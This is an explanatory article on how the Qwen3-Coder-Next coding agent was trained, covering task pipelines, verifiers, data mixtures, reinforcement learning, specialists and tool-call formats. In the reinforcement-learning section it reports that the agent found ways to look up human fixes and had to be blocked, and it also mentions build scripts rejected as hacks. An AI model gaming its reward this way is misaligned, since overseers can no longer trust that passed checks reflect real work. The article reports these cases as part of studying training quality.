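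A verifier that runs the code can also accept a wrong edit. The last row of the table is the agent's wrong first edit from the earlier example, and a verifier that ran only the new test would pass it. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pipeline for Python, checks the tests individually. At least one test from the pull request must fail before the fix, all that fail must pass afterwards, and the tests that passed before must still pass. A single exit code gives less information, but a script that runs the whole test file would also catch this error.

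Another risk when the agent writes the tests itself is that it can see the human fix, so it may test for details of that fix that aren't in the bug report, such as the name of a new helper function. Programmers' tests can have the same fault.

### From 33.3 million pull requests to 807,693 tasks

Chen and colleagues started with five years of GitHub pull requests. They removed those that changed too many files or lines and those without tests, and prioritized those linked to a bug report or other issue.

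| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 2021 to 2025 | about 33.3 million |
| Candidates after filtering | about 1 million |
| Finished tasks with a linked issue | 717,122 |
| Finished tasks from 2025 without a linked issue | 90,571 |
| All finished tasks | 807,693 |

The pipeline built a working task, with a verifier that passed the hacking check, for 75.9% of the candidates. Dividing the 717,122 tasks by that rate gives about 945,000 candidates, which fits the rounded figure of 1 million. The rate is well below the 94% from the trial of repeated validation, but Chen and colleagues don't say how they chose the pull requests for that trial, so 75.9% is the better guide to what the pipeline yields.

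For the 90,571 tasks without an issue, the pull request's title and description serve as the problem statement. Whoever wrote them already knew the solution, so they may reveal more about the fix than an issue would.

The finished tasks come from 52,960 repositories, an average of about 15 from each. A quarter are in Python, 22% in JavaScript or TypeScript and 15% in Go, while C and C++ together make up under 5%. About one pull request in 41 became a task. The selection favours projects that have tests and are easy to install, and it excludes the largest changes by design. An agent trained on these tasks gets little practice with old, untested code, where a programmer might want help most.

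Badertdinov and colleagues had a much lower yield. They began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, kept about 153,400 after filtering, and ended with 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or 14% of the filtered candidates. They had a language model read each repository's installation instructions and propose up to three recipes, which it could correct after an error. They also tried an agent, which sometimes did better but used far more computing power. The Qwen team could run an agent on every candidate partly because it had trained one that needed little computing power.

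### How good the builder is

The building agent runs on a version of Qwen3-Next that the team fine-tuned on records of successful builds. Chen and colleagues tested it on 320 pull requests, about 40 from each of eight language groups, all from repositories it had not trained on. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Valid tasks out of 320 | Success rate | Further scripts rejected as hacks |
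|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-Next | 251 | 78.44% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 249 | 77.81% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 242 | 75.62% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 223 | 69.69% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 173 | 54.06% | 17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 156 | 48.75% | 22 |

Chen and colleagues' model effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5. It led by two tasks out of 320, which is too few to support their claim that it surpasses Opus. Opus was better at Python (95% against 85%) and Rust (92% against 83%), and the Qwen model was better at C# (70% against 58%). Matching Opus is impressive for a model with 3 billion active parameters, and it matters for cost because the team had to run the builder about a million times. The much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B succeeded far less often, which suggests that fine-tuning accounts for much of the smaller model's performance.

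The fine-tuned model also produced fewer hacks than the Claude models, which isn't surprising, since its training data contained only builds without hacks. Gemini 3 Pro produced even fewer without such training.

Guo and colleagues report lower success rates on a different test. Using two models they had not fine-tuned for the job, they built valid environments for an average of 38.4% of 1,000 tasks in ten languages. They chose repositories with over 1,000 stars and deliberately included very large ones. Gemini 3 Flash reached 41% on their test, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro reached 70% on the Qwen team's. The models and agents differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the Qwen team's pull requests were easier to build.

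### How many of the tasks are flawed

A task can pass all the checks described so far and still be flawed. Chen and colleagues found vague problem statements, environments that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that didn't match the problem statement. In reinforcement learning, a mismatched test can penalize the model for a correct solution or reward it for a wrong one.

They therefore built another agent to judge the quality of each task from its description, environment and tests, and in some cases the human fix. On tasks with human labels, its verdict was right 78.72% of the time. A judge of this accuracy is useful as a filter, though its verdict on any single task is weak evidence. If 700 of 1,000 tasks were good, and the judge erred equally often on good and bad ones, it would keep about 551 good tasks and 64 bad ones. The share of good tasks would rise from 70% to about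 90%, but 149 good tasks would be thrown away.

The judge rated about the same share of tasks as high-quality in this collection as in SWE-rebench, and the collection is 38 times as large. That is a modest standard, since nobody checked the SWE-rebench tasks by hand either. Badertdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to label them and tested it on 413 human-labelled examples. The model was 79% accurate on whether the issue was clear, but 329 of the examples had the same label, so always giving that label would have scored 80%. On whether the tests were correct, the model scored 67%, compared with 56% for always giving the most common label. Chen and colleagues don't report the mix of labels behind their 78.72%, so it is hard to tell how much better their judge is than guessing.

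It is also unclear how many tasks the judge removed. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a quality agent that removed ambiguous tasks, inconsistent environments and misaligned tests "before final inclusion", but its appendix lists 807,693 tasks, exactly as many as the pipeline built. Most likely the table counts the tasks before this filter and the number that passed it is unpublished.

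### Bugs inserted into working code

The other collection instead starts with working code and adds bugs to it. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) takes a repository whose tests mostly pass, installs it once, and then breaks it in hundreds of ways. Binyuan Hui, who worked on *SWE-smith*, is a member of the Qwen team and a core contributor to Qwen3-Coder-Next. The Qwen team extended the method to several open datasets that already came with working environments.

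Applied to the repaired web shop, the main techniques work as follows:

- A rule-based edit needs no language model. A program parses `page_count` into a tree of operations and changes one of them. If it replaces the division with a multiplication, 101 products give 1,010 pages.
- For a deliberate bug, a language model sees the whole function and has instructions to introduce an error. It might change the 10 to a 12.
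- For a rewrite, the model sees only the function's header and description and writes the rest from scratch. Nobody asks for a bug, but the model may make a mistake of its own, such as adding one page instead of rounding up.

The pipeline then runs the project's existing tests and keeps the bug only if it makes tests fail and undoing the change makes them pass again. A language model writes a matching bug report, and the team leaves out the test files that expose the bug so that the agent can't read them.

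Rule-based edits are harder to apply across languages because each language has its own grammar. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a similar system that handles this by using tree-sitter, a parser that supports many languages, to find a suitable piece of code. The system then checks that the edit makes sense there, for example that a function contains a loop before altering one, and changes only the bytes in question. The broken program therefore still has valid syntax, and the agent can't find the bug by looking for a syntax error.

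The next table combines the counts from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* with two measurements from SWE-smith. One is the share of attempted bugs that broke at least one test. The other is the SWE-bench Verified score of a 7-billion-parameter model after training on 507 successful repairs of each type of bug.

| Technique | Bugs in the Qwen collection | Attempts that broke a test | Score of the small model |
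|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edit | 460,578 | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| Deliberate bug by a language model | 233,369 | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| Rewrite by a language model | 145,450 | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| Other | 12,501 | | |
| All | 851,898 | | |

These bugs come from only 5,019 repositories, an average of about 170 each. The technical report mentions more than nine programming languages, but the three Python datasets account for 98% of the total. Nearly all the practice in other languages therefore had to come from real pull requests.

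Inserting bugs is a popular way to create tasks because it is cheap. Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work on 50,137 tasks, though the money covered written bug reports for only 10,000 of them. Tasks from the same repository also share an environment, which saves storage. The dataset takes up 295 GB, whereas Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks with separate environments would need 50 to 150 TB.

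### What real and inserted bugs can teach

An inserted bug usually sits in one function, but many real bugs come from the way functions work together. Suppose the shop's `page_count` counts every product, but the page shows only those in stock. Each function matches its description, yet the last pages are empty. No change to a single operator would produce this bug, and an agent that had only practised on such changes might waste time looking for one.

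Sonwane and colleagues found evidence of this narrowness when they used a language model to help sort bugs by type. The inserted bugs in SWE-smith were heavily skewed towards faulty logic and conditions, while bugs from real projects covered a wider range. The inserted bugs were still about as large and as hard to fix as the real ones in SWE-bench Verified. Both sets involved 1.2 changed files on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 65.9% of the SWE-smith bugs and 70.8% of the real ones.

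The same researchers then collected bugs that an agent made by accident. They asked the agent to add a new feature to a working project without breaking anything, and kept the result whenever an existing test failed. These bugs involved 4.2 files on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 fixed only 41.4% of them. A model trained on 1,200 successful repairs of these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on about twice as many repairs of deliberate bugs.

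SWE-smith's results agree in part. The small model learned least from bugs that a language model wrote deliberately, which make up 27% of the Qwen team's inserted bugs. Reversing real pull requests worked best, at 9.2%, but simple rule-based edits were close behind, at 8.6%. The margins of error, 1.5 to 1.8 points, are too wide to rank the better techniques. Both studies trained models on at most a few thousand repairs, and the ranking might change with hundreds of thousands.

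Inserted bugs have another advantage over real ones besides lower cost. The model that writes the bug report can see the change and the failing tests, so the report and the tests usually concern the same fault. The artificial wording of these reports seems to do little harm. When Yang and colleagues trained on reversed pull requests, the small model scored 7.7% with reports written by a language model and 7.8% with the original human ones.

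Combining the collections therefore makes sense. The real bugs cover ten times as many repositories and many more languages, but some have vague reports or unfair tests. The inserted bugs give a cleaner signal but cover a narrower range of faults, nearly all in Python. The Qwen team reports no experiment that trains on each collection separately, so readers can't tell how much either contributed to Qwen3-Coder-Next.

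### Which 800,000?

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* uses the figure "approximately 800K" once in its main text, at the end of the paragraph on inserted bugs. Its appendix gives 851,898 for inserted bugs and 807,693 for tasks from real pull requests, which is much closer to 800K. The figure may come from an earlier count of the inserted bugs, or someone may have put it in the wrong paragraph.

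VentureBeat described the 800,000 tasks as real bug fixes from GitHub pull requests, which contradicts a sentence in the technical report but matches a table in its appendix. Either way, the figure covers about half of the 1,659,591 tasks in the team's two collections.

The press also reported the number of tasks built as the number used in training. According to The Decoder, Alibaba trained the model on 800,000 verifiable tasks, and VentureBeat mentions an "800k-task agentic training phase". Neither the technical report nor Alibaba's announcement says how many tasks the model trained on. Chen and colleagues report 500,000 successful agent runs for training, but these belong to a separate experiment, and one task can supply several runs.

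The team may have trained on far fewer tasks than it built. It discarded failed runs, and for reinforcement learning it also removed tasks that were too easy or that produced noisy failures. For comparison, Yang and colleagues built 50,137 tasks for SWE-smith, had a strong model attempt 8,686 of them, and trained their final model on 5,016 successful runs.

Reinforcement learning takes an especially large amount of computing power, because the model has to attempt each task several times. Sonwane and colleagues needed 50 hours on 64 H100 chips for 25 training steps. Each step used 64 bugs, with eight attempts per bug, for a total of 1,600 bugs. At that rate, going through the 807,693 real tasks once would take almost three years. Alibaba has far more chips and faster software, but it would still have had good reason to use only some of the tasks.

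## How the model was trained to act as an agent

The Qwen team used its verifiable tasks in two ways. The older Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted them, and the new model learned to imitate its successful attempts. Later, specialist versions of the new model attempted tasks themselves and learned from the results. Alibaba Cloud calls this "scaling agentic training" and contrasts it with relying only on more parameters.

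### Static code and agent runs

Agentic training means training a model on actions and their results rather than only on finished code. In the web-shop example, the finished code shows that `page_count` returns `ceil(products / 10)`. The record of the agent's run, called a trajectory, also contains the search for "page", the wrong first edit, the failing test and the correction. A model that has seen only finished code has had little practice at reading an error message and changing its approach.

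Even a pull request leaves most of this out. As *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of training for software agents, points out, it shows which files changed but not how the programmer found them or which test results led to revisions. The study writes an agent's choice at step t roughly as

aₜ ~ π(a | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the bug report, the a's are the agent's actions, the o's are the results that came back, and π is the probability the model gives to each possible next action. Static code contains no o's, so a model can't learn from it how to react to them.

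The table lists the stages in order. The four specialists all started from the fine-tuned model.

| Stage | What the model learned from | Comparisons the Qwen team published |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Code, pull requests, web pages, a teacher's agent runs | Rewriting web pages, packing documents, amount of agent data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Checked answers and agent runs | None |
| Web development specialist | Web projects that worked in a browser | None |
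| User experience specialist | Agent runs from many coding tools | Number of tool-call formats |
| Single-turn specialist | Its own attempts at short coding tasks | Scores over the course of training |
| Software engineering specialist | Its own attempts at fixing bugs in repositories | Scores over the course of training, with and without a block on cheating |
| Distillation | The four specialists | None |

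### What went into mid-training

Mid-training used the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on trillions of tokens from sources up to 30 September 2025. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, most of the data was natural, and the team added only as much synthetic data as the model needed for common user tasks. Too much synthetic data can make a model's answers less varied and the model harder to fine-tune. The team defines natural data loosely, though, and includes web pages that Qwen3-Coder-480B had rewritten.

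The code from GitHub covered 370 programming languages, up from 92 for the Qwen2.5-Coder series. Some of it was single files, but about 600 billion tokens were whole repositories. To fit these, the team raised the length of a training text from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. If the web shop defines `page_count` in one file and uses it in another, the model can learn the connection only when both files are in the same text. Cao and colleagues write that repository data helped more than single files, but they give no scores.

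The team also turned pull requests into exercises. Each contains a description of the problem, the code before the change, and the edit that fixed the problem. The code includes some unrelated files, so the model has to pick out the relevant ones. Nobody runs the code, so these exercises don't need a working environment and take far fewer resources than verifiable tasks.

Several smaller ingredients went in as well:

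- When Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote questions and answers from web documents, it could decline a document that was too poor. The team also tried having it rewrite documents as encyclopedia articles, but gave this up because the model sometimes invented references and web addresses.
- In fill-in-the-middle exercises, the model sees the code before and after a gap and predicts what is missing, as an editor's autocomplete does. Exercises in the form of search-and-replace edits worked better than the same amount in a chat format.
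- A little instruction-following data let the team test the model on ordinary requests while mid-training was still under way.

The Qwen team has not published the proportions of this mixture. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, note that Qwen combines pull requests with agent runs but does not explain exactly how. Their own mixture, for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, is 41% pull requests, 20% repositories, 20% repeated pretraining data and 10% agent runs, with long documents, code changes and system logs making up the rest. The Qwen team's mixture may have been quite different.

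### Rewriting web pages

The Qwen team compared mid-training on original web pages with mid-training on versions that Qwen3-Coder-480B had cleaned up, to see whether the rewriting helped.

| Test | Original pages | Rewritten pages |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus (short Python functions) | 54.38 | 63.09 |
| MultiPL-E (similar exercises in many languages) | 36.02 | 48.35 |
| CRUXEval (working out what a function does with a given input) | 57.13 | 58.94 |

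If the rewriting was the only difference between the two runs, it caused the gains of 8.7 and 12.3 points on the first two tests. Why it helped is less clear. It may have helped because the rewritten pages are tidier, or because the 480-billion-parameter model that wrote every sentence of them passed on some of its skill. Repeating the clean-up with a much weaker model would help separate the two explanations.

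Cao and colleagues don't give the size of the test model, the amount of data or the number of runs. The finished Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 86.56 on EvalPlus and 88.23 on MultiPL-E, so the comparison probably used a much weaker model or an early checkpoint, and the advantage may have shrunk by the end of training. All three tests use short pieces of code and measure whether the model can write or read a function, which is only part of what an agent has to do.

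### Packing documents without cutting them

To turn documents of different lengths into training texts of equal length, the usual method joins all the documents into one long string and cuts it at regular intervals. These cuts can split documents. In an example from *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024), five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and the training length is 8, so cutting after every eighth token splits three of them.

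Best-fit packing instead splits only the documents that are too long, so the 14-token document becomes pieces of 8 and 6 tokens. It then sorts the pieces by size and puts each one into the fullest text that still has room for it. This produces four texts with 8, 7, 6 + 2 and 5 + 3 tokens. Only one document is split, and one position is empty. On real data, the method produced at most 0.01% more training texts than cutting did.

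Cuts do harm because they separate related text. If a variable is defined before a cut and used after it, the model learns to use names it has never seen defined. Ding and colleagues trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch with each method, and best-fit packing improved results on context-following tests by a relative 16.8%. Cuts are especially harmful in agent runs because the tool descriptions usually appear only at the start, so the text after a cut contains tool calls without the descriptions that show their correct format.

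The Qwen team tested the method in a pilot study with 73 billion training tokens. The trained models proposed patches for bugs from SWE-bench, and the team measured how similar each patch was to the human fix and how often the models returned no patch. The results are averages over three versions of the test, two of which gave the models the location of the bug or the file that contained it.

| Method | Documents cut | Similarity to the human fix | Empty patches |
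|---|---|---|---|
| Join and cut | 30.2% | 16.68% | 38.94% |
| Start each text with a whole document | 17.8% | 17.24% | 35.84% |
| Best-fit packing | 0.0% | 17.82% | 36.26% |
| Best-fit packing, overlong documents split | 0.0% | 20.17% | 25.01% |
| Best-fit packing, overlong documents dropped | 0.0% | 20.84% | 24.34% |

The team chose the version of best-fit packing that splits overlong documents. Compared with joining and cutting, it raised similarity by 3.5 points and reduced empty patches by 13.9 points. Best-fit packing alone accounts for only a third of the first gain and a fifth of the second. The rest came from how overlong documents were handled, and Cao and colleagues don't explain what plain best-fit packing did with those. Discarding overlong documents worked slightly better than splitting them, which suggests that fragments of huge documents add little to training. The team concludes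 that a longer training text may be the best remedy.

All five rows used the same number of tokens, so the study isolates packing fairly well. But its measures are crude, because a correct patch can look quite different from the human one, as `(products + 9) // 10` does in the web-shop example. Nobody ran the patches, and the models used no tools, so the study can't show how much the method helped the finished agent.

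### Learning from a teacher's runs

Qwen3-Coder-480B, the teacher model, attempted the tasks in several scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. The team discarded runs that failed the task, lacked a proper ending or contained malformed tool calls. At this stage, feedback from the environments affected the teacher's actions and determined which runs the team kept, while the new model was trained only on the records of those runs.

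To measure the effect of such data, Chen and colleagues ran a separate experiment for SWE-Universe, training a Qwen3-Next model on their 500,000 successful runs. The runs average about 60,000 tokens each, almost twice the old training length. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61% in 2,000 training steps. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with bugs in other programming languages, it rose from about 31% to over 46%.

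The experiment compares one model before and after training on the runs, so it shows that the training helped but not which property of the runs mattered. Chen and colleagues credit the variety of languages for the large gain on the multilingual test, but they didn't train a second model on Python tasks alone. They also didn't try an equal number of runs on inserted bugs, which would have shown whether real pull requests are worth the extra effort.

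It is also unclear how much of the gain remains after the later training stages, which also teach the model to work as an agent. Singhal and colleagues tested this with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They gave one copy 100 billion tokens of mid-training that included agent runs, a second copy the same amount without agent runs, and a third copy no mid-training. All three then went through identical fine-tuning.

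| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent runs | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent runs | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The agent runs made up a tenth of the data but produced most of the gain. Singhal and colleagues trained each version once and caution that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so mid-training without agent runs may not have helped on these tests. With 500 billion tokens, the small model gained 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.0 on the multilingual test. A larger Nemotron model gained 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost 1.1 on the multilingual test. It did improve from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks.

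*daVinci-Dev* found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a fairly weak set of agent runs, the model scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified without mid-training and 46.4% after mid-training on 69 billion tokens of reworked pull requests. With fine-tuning on better runs, the same mid-training raised the score only from 56.6% to 58.2%. Good fine-tuning can evidently make up for much of what a model missed earlier. Chen and colleagues measured the 11-point rise in the SWE-Universe experiment during mid-training, so it probably overstates what mid-training added to the finished Qwen3-Coder-Next.

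Pull requests are still useful training data. Without fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% after mid-training on agent runs alone and 54.8% after mid-training on both agent runs and Python pull requests. A model may learn how to work with its tools from the runs, while the pull requests expose it to many more kinds of code changes.

### Should the model learn to predict tool results?

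An agent run contains text from two sources, the model's own actions and the results that the tools return. In training on such a record, the error to be reduced is

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token xᵢ. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to predict and 0 for tokens that it only has to read.

Chen and colleagues set the mask to 1 everywhere, so their model also learned to predict what a file would contain or what a failing test would print. They hoped this would turn it into a "coding world model", one that can predict what a command will do.

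Singhal and colleagues tested both settings, and their results clearly count against this idea. After identical fine-tuning, their model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified when mid-training had masked the tool results and 27.5% when it hadn't. They suggest that tool results are often so long and noisy that learning to predict them takes capacity away from learning to act. The gap is far larger than they expect from chance, but they used an earlier version of their fine-tuning recipe and a different family of models.

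Chen and colleagues published no masked version for comparison, so their gain may have come despite this choice. It is also unknown which setting the Qwen team used for the released model. Cao and colleagues mention masking only for highly repetitive text, such as the header many projects repeat at the top of every file.

### Fine-tuning with a simulated user and a judge

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to respond to requests consistently. The data came from Alibaba's in-house alignment and safety collections, successful agent runs, and questions based on technical documentation. The team filtered the answers in two steps.

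In the first step, an agent acted as the user and tried out each answer. Suppose the web shop's programmer asks how to run a single test, and the answer gives a command. The simulated user runs the command and looks at the output. If the command includes an option that doesn't exist, it fails and the example is removed from the training data.

A command can work without being a good answer, so the second step compared answers. The team's strongest in-house models wrote several answers to each request, and a judging model compared every pair on factual accuracy, usefulness and style. The team used the resulting ranking for fine-tuning.

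Cao and colleagues report "consistent improvements" in clarity, style and anticipating the user's next question, but give no scores with and without either step. The judge could also have given high scores to answers that merely sound good, a known risk when one language model grades another.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) provides an example of a published comparison of training data for this stage. A model fine-tuned only on agent runs, some of them by Qwen3-Coder-480B, solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding simpler exercises in finding bugs, repairing code and writing tests raised this to 49.9%. With four attempts per bug, the share solved at least once rose from 62.8% to 65.2%. The gains are modest and the study is preliminary, but the results can help other developers decide which data to include.

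### Four specialists

The Qwen team then trained four copies of the fine-tuned model for different kinds of work.

The web development specialist learned from projects that had passed checks in a real browser. A model that can interpret images first checked screenshots for missing content and broken layouts. A program then clicked buttons and filled in forms, and the model compared screenshots from before and after. This second check would catch a "next page" button that looked fine but did nothing.

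The team's training of the user experience specialist focused on everyday work in code editors and command-line tools, where the main difficulty was writing tool calls in the format each scaffold requires.

The single-turn specialist answered coding questions in one response, without tools. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, using unit tests to check its answers. Its tasks included the competition problems common in such training, as well as using libraries, handling files, working in several languages and repairing security flaws. To generate the unit tests automatically, the team had models write many solutions and candidate tests for each task, then kept the tests on which most solutions agreed. If seven of ten versions of `page_count` return 11 for 101 products, 11 becomes the expected answer. This works when most solutions are correct, but if most share a mistake, the model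 is rewarded for repeating it.

The software engineering specialist fixed bugs in repositories, using tools over many turns. Its training relied most directly on the verifiable tasks.

### How the reward works

During training, this specialist model attempted tasks and received a reward at the end of each attempt, based mainly on whether it had completed the task. It was penalized for reaching the maximum number of turns without finishing and, separately, for malformed tool calls. The tasks didn't overlap with those used for fine-tuning, so the model couldn't repeat solutions it had already seen.

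Cao and colleagues don't give the size of the penalties or name the learning algorithm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MegaFlow*, give both for an earlier setup that the Qwen team used on other models. Each training step took 64 tasks and made 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in all. A run that hadn't ended after 100 turns received a penalty of 0.5. The algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

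Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Each update can change the model only by a limited amount.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the web-shop bug succeed and get a reward of 1, 10 end with a wrong fix and get 0, and 2 never finish and get −0.5. The mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation 0.50. A successful attempt then has an A of about +1.6, a wrong fix −0.4 and an unfinished run −1.4. Training therefore discourages wrong fixes, and discourages unfinished runs more strongly. The specialist's runs still grew much longer during training, so the penalty can't have pushed it strongly towards giving up early.

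The reward for solving the task applies to the whole run rather than to each step. If the agent finds the right function at once but then makes a mistake in the formula, training makes the good search less likely along with the bad edit. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many attempts, which is one reason reinforcement learning requires so many.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

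If all 16 attempts at a task earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. It therefore makes sense to estimate beforehand how often the model solves each task and to remove those it always or never solves. Zhang and colleagues did this with four collections:

| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 1,219 | 50% |
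| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 6,390 | 30% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 4,723 | 924 | 20% |
| Synthesized by the team | 30,274 | 15,017 | 50% |
| All | 58,771 | 23,550 | 40% |

A task with a pass rate of zero may be too hard, or it may be broken, for example because its test rejects correct solutions. The filter removes both kinds without distinguishing between them. If it is applied only once, at the start of training, it also removes tasks that are too hard for the model at first but might be suitable after 50 training steps.

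The team also filtered tasks by pass rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, but it hasn't published the thresholds.

### Running the attempts

Many attempts have to run at once, and the Qwen team's MegaFlow system handles each in three steps. The agent first works on the task in its environment. A separate container then runs the verifier. Finally, a post-processing step reads the outcome and extracts the figures needed for training or evaluation.

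Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which each attempt ran on a small rented machine with 8 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They compared this with running up to 50 attempts on one very large machine. The small machines took about 100 minutes whether they handled one task or 10,000 at once. The large ones slowed down, partly because many environments had to be downloaded through one network connection.

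Running 2,000 attempts cost $1,006 on the small machines and $1,470 on the large ones. At the small machines' rate of about 50 cents per attempt, a training step with 1,024 attempts costs roughly $515, and 100 steps cost about $51,500. These figures presumably exclude the graphics chips that run and train the model. The total is small for Alibaba but considerable for a university group.

### What reinforcement learning added

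The published before-and-after scores for reinforcement learning on the SWE-Universe tasks come from a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Chen and colleagues trained it on these tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The automatically written verifiers therefore give a usable training signal, even though some of the tasks are flawed. The experiment doesn't show whether these tasks work better than others, since there was no second run on a different collection. The score also fluctuated during training, so the gain looks slightly larger at the peak than it would if averaged over the last steps.

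Chen and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship at the time, which reached 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Without a score from before the training, it is hard to tell how much the method helped, because a flagship model might have scored nearly as high without it.

The Qwen3-Coder-Next technical report plots the software engineering specialist's score on SWE-bench Verified, which rises over the training steps. The agent had found ways to look up the human fixes, so the team added a block during this training to stop this. The curve is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning improved the specialist, but users can download only the model produced by the next stage.

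### Merging the specialists

The Qwen team combined the four specialists into one model through distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate others, called teachers. The student was the fine-tuned model from which all four specialists had started. Offering the specialists separately would be awkward because the four would take up 640 GB together at 16 bits per parameter, and another program would have to route each request to the right one.

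In distillation, the student may learn from complete answers the teachers wrote, or it may learn to match the probabilities a teacher gives to every possible next token, which provides more information per example. Cao and colleagues don't say which method they used, how much data it took or how they balanced the four teachers.

The Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report also gives no scores comparing the specialists with the merged model that Alibaba released. So it is unclear whether the software engineering specialist fixes more bugs than the merged model, or whether the merged model gained from combining the four specialists.

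Alibaba says the model learns "directly from environment feedback". The specialists did so during reinforcement learning, but the released model was distilled from them in this last stage. Unless the distillation also involved running code, the released model learned by imitating models that had received the feedback, much as it had learned from Qwen3-Coder-480B.

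## Scaffolds and tool-call formats

A model can't edit a file or run a test by itself, so a coding agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. The scaffold determines which tools the model gets, how it must format tool calls, how much of a long test output it sees and what happens after a mistake. Even if the model finds the right edit, it fails if the scaffold can't parse its tool call. The Qwen team tried to reduce this risk by training Qwen3-Coder-Next on many tool-call formats.

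### One model in seven scaffolds

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scaffold affects scores. It tested seven general-purpose scaffolds on the same 350 bug reports with the same time limit, running each scaffold three times with each of three models. With every model, GenericAgent scored lowest and Hermes Agent scored highest.

| Model | GenericAgent | Hermes Agent |
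|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% |

Qwen 3.6-flash in its best scaffold did as well as GLM 5.1 in its worst. The effect of a scaffold depends on the model, so no fixed correction would make such scores comparable. The nanobot scaffold scored 10.3 points below Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.6-flash but only 2.1 points below it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The highest-scoring scaffold isn't always the cheapest. With Qwen 3.6-flash, GenericAgent cost about 29 cents per solved bug and Hermes Agent about 47 cents.

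A small difference in procedure can matter even more. In the OpenClaw scaffold, GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the bugs when it had to write its changes as a patch, and 71.2% when it edited the files with tools and the test software generated the patch. Most of the patches the model wrote itself failed because errors such as wrong line numbers prevented the software from applying them.

### The same edit in two formats

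Suppose the agent in the web-shop example wants to fix `page_count` and also reject negative numbers. In JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, the call could look like this:

```json
{"name": "edit_file",
 "arguments": {
  "path": "shop/pages.py",
  "old": "    return products // 10",
  "new": "    if products < 0:\n        raise ValueError(\"negative count\")\n    return ceil(products / 10)"}}
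```

An XML-style call puts each value between an opening and a closing tag. With simplified tag names, the same edit looks like this:

```
<edit_file>
<path>shop/pages.py</path>
<old>    return products // 10</old>
<new>    if products < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative count")
    return ceil(products / 10)</new>
</edit_file>
```

A JSON string begins and ends with a quotation mark and can't contain an actual line break. The model therefore has to escape these characters in the code, writing every line break as `\n` and every quotation mark as `\"`. The three new lines above need four escapes, and a file of several hundred lines could need a thousand. If the model leaves a quotation mark unescaped, the string ends too early and the scaffold can't parse the call.

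Backslashes cause subtler errors. If the code contains `\n`, the model has to write `\\n`. With only one backslash, the call is valid, but the scaffold puts a real line break into the file, which may break the program. Software can also escape text that another program has already escaped. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how earlier templates risked this by converting all tool arguments to JSON, including those already in JSON. The Qwen3 template first checks whether the arguments need converting.

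In the XML-style format, the scaffold copies everything between the tags verbatim, so the model can write code as it would appear in a file. Unlike real XML, the format doesn't require escaping the `<` in `products < 0`. The Qwen team designed its own version, `qwen3_coder`, for calls that contain long pieces of code. Such formats can fail when the code itself contains the closing tag.

### Errors between the model and the scaffold

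Many scaffolds expect tool calls in JSON even when the model writes them in an XML-style format. A parser in the software that runs the model translates between the two formats, and a bug in the parser can look like an error by the model.

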